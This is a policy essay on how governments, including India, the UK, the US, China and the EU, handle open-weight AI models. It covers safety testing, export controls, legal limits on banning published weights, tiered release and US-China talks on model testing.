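In early 2025 Indian officials treated DeepSeek's model differently from its app. The IT minister said India would host the model on Indian servers to protect users' data. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek's app on office computers, because of the risk to confidential documents.

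Indian law does not require anyone to test an imported model before an Indian company adopts it. In March 2024 the government told large platforms to get permission before offering under-tested models, but withdrew the demand two weeks later. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. They rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a national AI Safety Institute that does research and develops tests. This approach suits a country that wants many people to adopt AI quickly, but it leaves small companies to judge the safety of foreign models with whatever expertise they have.

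### The United Kingdom's tests without a law

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company, so the United Kingdom also depends on decisions made elsewhere. The government's main response has been to learn as much as it can about other people's models. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

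AISI publishes some of its findings, such as its measurements of hacking ability, and gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests. It has to negotiate with developers for early access to models and for unfiltered versions of closed models, but it can test published weights as often as it likes.

AISI is not a regulator. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United Kingdom had no framework aimed at open-weight models. They expected a bill that year, probably resembling parts of the EU's AI Act, but the UK had still not passed a frontier AI law by late 2026. AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights, but no British law could have delayed the release.

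The tests are still useful to a country that relies on foreign models. AISI can warn hospitals and banks about a model's ability before criminals learn to use it, and the warning is equally useful whether the model is American or Chinese. South Korea and India have their own safety institutes, but AISI's results are also available to countries that could never afford one. Testing alone cannot make a developer fix the problems an institute finds.

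### What ministers said in Paris and Chengdu

Two international statements have endorsed open AI, and both left the difficult questions to national governments. The first came from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its text (CNW, 2025) bases the participants' work on science, on policy standards, and on solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". A country can support that phrase and still restrict almost any model, as long as it does so by law.

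Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, including China, while Özcan and colleagues later gave a total of 64. South Korea, Switzerland, India and Singapore signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his summit speech. Neither government objected specifically to open models, so their refusal to sign isn't evidence that they oppose such models.

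Digital ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026. In their statement (APEC, 2026), they encouraged members to back open-source models and projects that have "strong security assurance" during both development and use. They said members should also respect security, data protection and intellectual property. A separate APEC forum on AI used almost the same words. APEC's 21 members include the United States, China, South Korea and Singapore, but not India, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

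The American signature is striking because the White House had accused Moonshot of covert distillation only the day before. But the wording doesn't require either side to concede anything. The ministers did not define "strong security assurance" or say who should provide it, and they acknowledged that members have different AI policies. Washington can argue that a model distilled from Anthropic's doesn't respect intellectual property, and Beijing can argue that K3 meets every condition. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint quoted in The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), thinks the phrase helps governments that are nervous about open models but want to test and use them. The developer of a downloaded model can't provide that assurance for deployment, though, because other people decide how to run it.

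### How much independence open weights give

A country with its own copy of a model still needs hardware, newer models and suppliers that remain free to export them. Supporters of sovereign AI argue that having a copy ends the country's dependence on foreign companies and governments, but this is true only of the model file.

Hardware is the most immediate constraint. South Korea is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 high-performance chips, partly to reduce its reliance on overseas resources, according to the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). The purchase reduces its need for foreign cloud companies, but the B200 chips in its model contest come from Nvidia, as do those in the supercomputer that trained Apertus. The abandoned American export rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips that India, Switzerland and Singapore could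 buy, while exempting South Korea and the United Kingdom as allies. Upstage earned credit in the Korean contest for using chips designed by FuriosaAI, a Korean company, though a Taiwanese manufacturer makes them.

A country can reduce this dependence by using smaller models. The May 2026 version of SEA-LION needs about 51 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on one Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill about 20 H100s. Chips that a country already owns also keep working until they wear out, even if the supplier stops selling.

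The need for newer models is harder to avoid. AI Singapore released a version of SEA-LION built on Qwen3-32B and, only six months later, one built on Qwen3.6-27B. It could have kept improving the older base with regional data, but it evidently expected more from Alibaba's newer model. Alibaba could stop publishing such models at any time, and it has already withheld its latest flagship. The harm would depend on the use. A court could translate documents with the same model for years, while a bank's security team would soon face attackers using better models.

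Export rules could interrupt the supply of models even if the developer wanted to continue. China's draft Announcement 48 would require licences for the largest models but wouldn't apply to weights that are already public. Shivam reports that the uncertainty for Indian businesses therefore concerns future releases and whether cloud companies outside China can still arrange to host them. The current SEA-LION is built on a model with about 27 billion parameters, far below the draft's threshold of two trillion, so the size test wouldn't affect it. A country that runs Chinese weights on American chips still depends on the export policies of both governments.

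Nobody can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that a country already holds, so an order like the one against Anthropic in June would not affect that copy. All of K3 fits on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive, so a government could cheaply store every important open-weight model as a precaution, along with the software to run it. If a supplier then cut the country off, the country would lose only whatever advantage the supplier's newest model had over the stored ones.

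Only users who store their own copy of an open model have this protection. A company that rents K3 from an American host loses access if the host withdraws it. A stored model also becomes a weaker substitute for the supplier's current models every year, so the supplier's threat to cut off access slowly becomes more serious again. A country can avoid this only if it can train a successor. Other countries can follow Apertus's recipe, but they still need thousands of chips and the expertise to use them.

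## Whether national rules hold when weights cross borders

A government can regulate an open-weight model only through people and companies it has power over, and those involved with Kimi K3 are spread across several countries. A Beijing company trained the model, allegedly on American chips in Thailand, and published the weights on Hugging Face, an American site. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

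### Where each government can act

| Stage | Who can act | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States and the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Lawful sales of the best chips | Smuggling, Chinese-made chips, more efficient training |
| Training | The government where the developer or data centre is | Training that breaks its rules | Training elsewhere |
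| Publication | The developer's home government | The release itself | Releases by developers elsewhere |
| Hosting site | The government where the site is based | Downloads from that site | Copies on other sites |
| Cloud provider | The government where the provider is based or sells | Rental to most businesses | Hosts abroad and privately owned hardware |
| User | The user's own government | Use by public bodies and law-abiding companies | Private use that nobody reports |

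The United States has the most influence over chips. The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under an export licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China wants to build its own. Chip controls can delay the next Chinese model or make it weaker, but they do nothing about K3. They may even have encouraged open releases by leaving Chinese companies without enough chips to serve customers. Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but no longer determine which country leads in AI.

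Only the Chinese government had direct power to prevent K3's release. The 1.56 terabytes of weights take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so a government that objected the next morning would have been too late to prevent the first copies. The US government could order Hugging Face to remove the files, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and Mistral distributed some of its early models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that needs no central site.

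Cloud providers are a better place to intervene, at least for very large models. Few businesses own the hardware to run K3, so most would lose access if their hosts stopped offering it. Bessent threatened two penalties in July. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would keep chips from the company but would not forbid anyone to download K3. Financial sanctions would forbid most dealings with Moonshot, so a large cloud company, which needs a signed agreement with Moonshot to offer K3, would probably have to stop. A small host that needs no agreement would have a better case for continuing, though its lawyers might advise against it.

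Governments can most easily control their own use of a model. The October order against DeepSeek excluded its products from federal civilian procurement and from agencies' systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 available to commercial customers through its cloud. Private companies have to work out their own legal position. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns companies that handle export-controlled technology that how they use a Chinese model could break American rules.

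### Why export control fits published weights badly

Export controls restrict who may receive something. They suit a machine tool, which has a buyer and a destination, but can be extended to a hosted model. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the order: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Treating access to a model as an export was new. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export under American law.

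The order was poorly suited even to a closed model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut out everybody. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a closed model's weights stay in the United States while people worldwide use its abilities, which makes it hard to say what has been exported. Anthropic could at least comply, but if Commerce had sent a similar letter about a model whose weights were already public, the developer would have had no way to cut off access.

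American export rules also generally exclude published technology. Anyone may share software or technical information abroad without a licence if it is freely available to the public, for instance on a website. The Biden administration kept this exclusion in its rule of 13 January 2025, which placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from the contrast between these controls and the broad exclusion for published weights.

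There was some logic in treating open and closed weights differently. If a strong model is already public, controlling a weaker closed one protects nothing, and the American rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The distinction made less sense for a new model stronger than any open one, because an American developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to a single company in India but not to publish them for everyone. China's draft of October 2026 would similarly grant automatic licences for publishing weights but not for selling a private copy. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the American rule, two days before most of it was due to apply.

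Commerce could narrow the exclusion for published technology, as it did in 2020 for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Those files stay under export control even when somebody posts them online. The precedent shows that a file's function can justify an exception. But people abroad can download anything posted publicly, so a similar rule for model weights would also restrict publication at home, and anyone releasing weights publicly would in effect need a licence to publish.

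Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the American constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech and struck down export licensing for it, although the court later withdrew that opinion. The comparison with weights is imperfect, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other and nobody reads weights that way. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code was speech but still allowed a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

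A licence based on tests of dangerous abilities would therefore have a better chance in court than one based on a model's nationality or political answers. When American courts have allowed officials to license speech in advance, as with film censorship, they have required the government to decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt review by a judge. The June order is a poor example to follow because it came in an unpublished letter and, as The National Law Review notes, never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

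### What a ban would require

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A government would first need a legal basis. The US president's emergency economic powers do not cover the import or export of "informational materials", and American courts blocked President Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok partly for that reason. Congress later passed a law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. That law applied to app stores and hosting companies, and a ban on foreign models could similarly apply to Hugging Face and the cloud companies. But a downloaded model, unlike TikTok, works without any connection to its developer's servers.

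The government would then have to define what it had banned. A list of forbidden files would be easy to evade, since changing one weight produces a different file. A ban on every model derived from a Chinese one would be much broader. Lawfare reports that in June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials would have to decide whether an American company could use Rio's model, and would need a way to prove the origin of models whose makers did not disclose it. Cursor's coding model, which Anysphere built on a Kimi model, would raise the same problem inside the United States.

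The ban's effect would also depend on whether it covered American cloud companies' operations abroad. If it did, a Brazilian business that rented Qwen from one of them would lose access to the model because of a decision in Washington. President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that America's ability to "turn off the switch" would harm its own AI companies as well as the economies that build on them. Such a ban would give foreign customers a reason to avoid American clouds too.

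So a ban could keep a model out of most American businesses, but it is much less likely to keep the model from criminals, who can use the copies already in circulation. Another Just Security article similarly predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American innovation and influence. It proposes assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable form of release.

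### Kimi K3 and a larger successor under four sets of rules

K3's training compute is the main unknown, because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained the model on. Two plausible amounts of text give a rough range for the compute, assuming six operations per token for each of K3's 104 billion active weights.

- With 15.5 trillion tokens, as for K2, the total would be about 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP.
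- With 36 trillion tokens, as for Alibaba's Qwen3, it would be about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The upper figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. K3's ability doesn't establish how much compute its training used, because Moonshot AI says design and training improvements made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability.

Now suppose that Moonshot publishes a successor in 2027 under the same licence as K3. The model has six trillion weights, of which 250 billion are active, and training it on 80 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that China has adopted its draft catalogue unchanged.

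| Rules | Kimi K3, published in July 2026 | The successor, published in 2027 | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulated: full documentation, and perhaps the systemic-risk duties | Regulated: all the systemic-risk duties | Whether K3's training passed 10^25 FLOP |
| US federal | Untouched | Untouched | Whether officials extend their review to open models |
| California | Training-data summary only | Also a report on the model and incident reports | Whether Moonshot earns enough to owe a safety framework too; whether the state can make it comply |
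| China | No licence, because the weights were public before the draft | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically | The final catalogue; whether the model counts as an attack tool |

K3 would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold if it were trained on slightly more than 16 trillion tokens, only 3% more than K2. It has probably passed, since later rounds of training also count. In any case, Moonshot's licence rules out the open-source exemption, which requires both a licence like Apache and training compute below the threshold. The successor's compute is twelve times the threshold, so it would not qualify under any licence.

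Neither model needs federal permission in the United States. The voluntary review covers closed models, according to the press reports, and American export rules do not apply to a Chinese company posting its own model online. The successor would, however, exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold used by both California and China's draft. ChinaTalk traces that threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Crossing it would require a public report in California but an export licence under China's draft.

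K3 would have needed a Chinese licence if Moonshot had first published it under the new catalogue, because of the model's size and perhaps its ranking. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures place K3 within one generation of the American frontier.

Most of these rules depend on compute, size or licence terms. Only China's proposed ban on attack tools would make the legality of publishing either model depend directly on whether it has a dangerous ability. In practice, China could stop the successor's release before anyone had a copy, while the EU and California could mainly demand documents and impose penalties. A fine means little to a company without European income or assets, but Moonshot has something to lose because it wants foreign customers for its API and agreements with foreign cloud companies.

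### If one country holds back

Opponents of restrictions often argue that a country gains nothing by withholding a model, because someone elsewhere will publish a similar one. This argument holds when an equally capable model is already public. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, so withholding it would have protected hardly anyone. But the comparison has to cover the specific dangerous ability, because two models with the same average score may differ in hacking or biology.

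The argument is weaker when a release would be the first of its kind, because withholding the model then buys time, though how much depends on how soon competitors release something similar. K3 got further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated network attack that British and American testers ran, so its release did add to what open models could do. But Z.ai published the more capable GLM-5.3 in August. If that model is at least as good as K3 at attacking networks, Moonshot could have delayed the danger by only a few weeks. Withholding would matter more for an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview in every respect. No open model is known to do so, and releasing one could end the head start that defenders still have.

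If *k* other developers each have an independent probability *q* of publishing an equal model within six months, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 20%, that chance is 49% with three developers and 89% with ten. A single developer's restraint therefore matters more at the frontier, where there are few rivals, than a year behind it.

The formula treats developers' decisions as independent, but one government can influence several developers at once. Ding and Anderson reported that several Chinese developers held something back after Beijing proposed its ban on attack tools, so policy apparently affects what they publish. American developers have held back too. Both governments are still deciding what to allow, so it is a mistake to treat the other side's releases as fixed.

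The events of June don't prove that restraint fails, though they are sometimes taken as proof. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic, which Lawfare calls the market's reply, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order and so can't have built it in response. GLM-5.2 also didn't replace what Anthropic had withdrawn. According to The National Law Review, CAISI judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model about six months older. The release gave customers a good model that Washington couldn't switch off, but it didn't give criminals an open equivalent of Mythos.

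A better version of the argument concerns influence. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that if the United States prohibited open models, Chinese ones would spread through other countries, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Closed American models could not fully compete, because open ones are often cheaper and easier to adapt. Hedlin wants the government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that developers of closed models sell developers of open models the right to distil them.

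This is a strong reason not to prohibit all open models, but a poor reason to publish one that fails a test for dangerous abilities, since a country can release its safer models and withhold that one. Hedlin's plan also depends on technical progress, because he expects American researchers to find safeguards that users can't easily remove, and most attempts so far have failed.

### Tiered release and common tests

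Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose a middle course, in which a developer may open a model only as far as the developer has shown to be safe. A capable model might start as a hosted service, then go to selected researchers, and become a public download only after further tests. They want government safety institutes to define the threats, the tests and the thresholds. They also suggest borrowing the "safety case", in which a developer states precisely why a system is safe enough and supports each claim with evidence. Formal international standards could follow, but writing them takes too long for the institutes to wait.

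Özcan and colleagues give an example of what happens without common standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons. A version of DeepSeek's R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks was free to download. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell because the two companies had not run comparable tests.

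Open and closed models would take the same tests, which MacCarthy and Amodei also favour, but the result required for release need not be the same. A hosted model can pass because its provider monitors users and blocks abuse, whereas an open model has to be acceptable even after somebody has removed its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues worried that the EU might examine closed models thoroughly and let similar open ones through with little oversight, as the American review reportedly does.

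One objection is that a worst-case test like OpenAI's takes specialists and a good deal of computing time, which a university or start-up may not have. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, says that part of the dispute is whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest AI companies. Exempting weaker models or publicly funding the tests would help, but neither would do much for a small company with an unusually capable model, which would still have to wait for the results.

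The middle tier is also fragile, as the leak of Llama's weights in 2023 showed. Researchers could work on the developer's own machines instead, but with less independence.

Trust is harder to establish between rival countries. Moonshot may not want to give unreleased weights to American officials, and OpenAI is very unlikely to give its own to Chinese officials. Each country could run an agreed set of tests at home and exchange the results, but each would have to trust the other's results. Open weights make those results easier to check, because anyone can repeat the tests after release and expose a false report. That would be too late to prevent the release, but it would make the next false report riskier. Even the institutes of friendly countries have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues describe Singapore's as more interested in how people apply AI than in the most advanced models.

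Enforcement remains national, so a capable developer in a country that refuses to take part can publish what everyone else has withheld. The scheme can still be useful without every country, since very few can produce a frontier model. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks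 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the channel's staff nor the response to an alert had been made public.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar found no public explanation of how either government would check compliance. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might hold AI back, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported.

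None of these accounts mentions open weights. Testing before release could include them, since Bessent referred to "advanced models", but an exchange of methods would not oblige either side to withhold a model that failed. The incident channel would also be less useful for open models. If a hosted Chinese model were used to attack American computers, Beijing could make the company shut it down. If the attacker were running a downloaded copy, Chinese officials could not stop it, though a warning could still help defenders repair their systems.

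Hedlin thinks an agreement on open weights is harder to reach because China publishes most of the strongest open models, so American proposals to restrict them may look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. If both countries had open models near the frontier, each would give up something comparable by accepting the same limits. They could start by committing to test every model above an agreed level of ability for hacking and biological risks before publishing its weights, and to tell the other government the result. This narrower commitment would burden both about equally.
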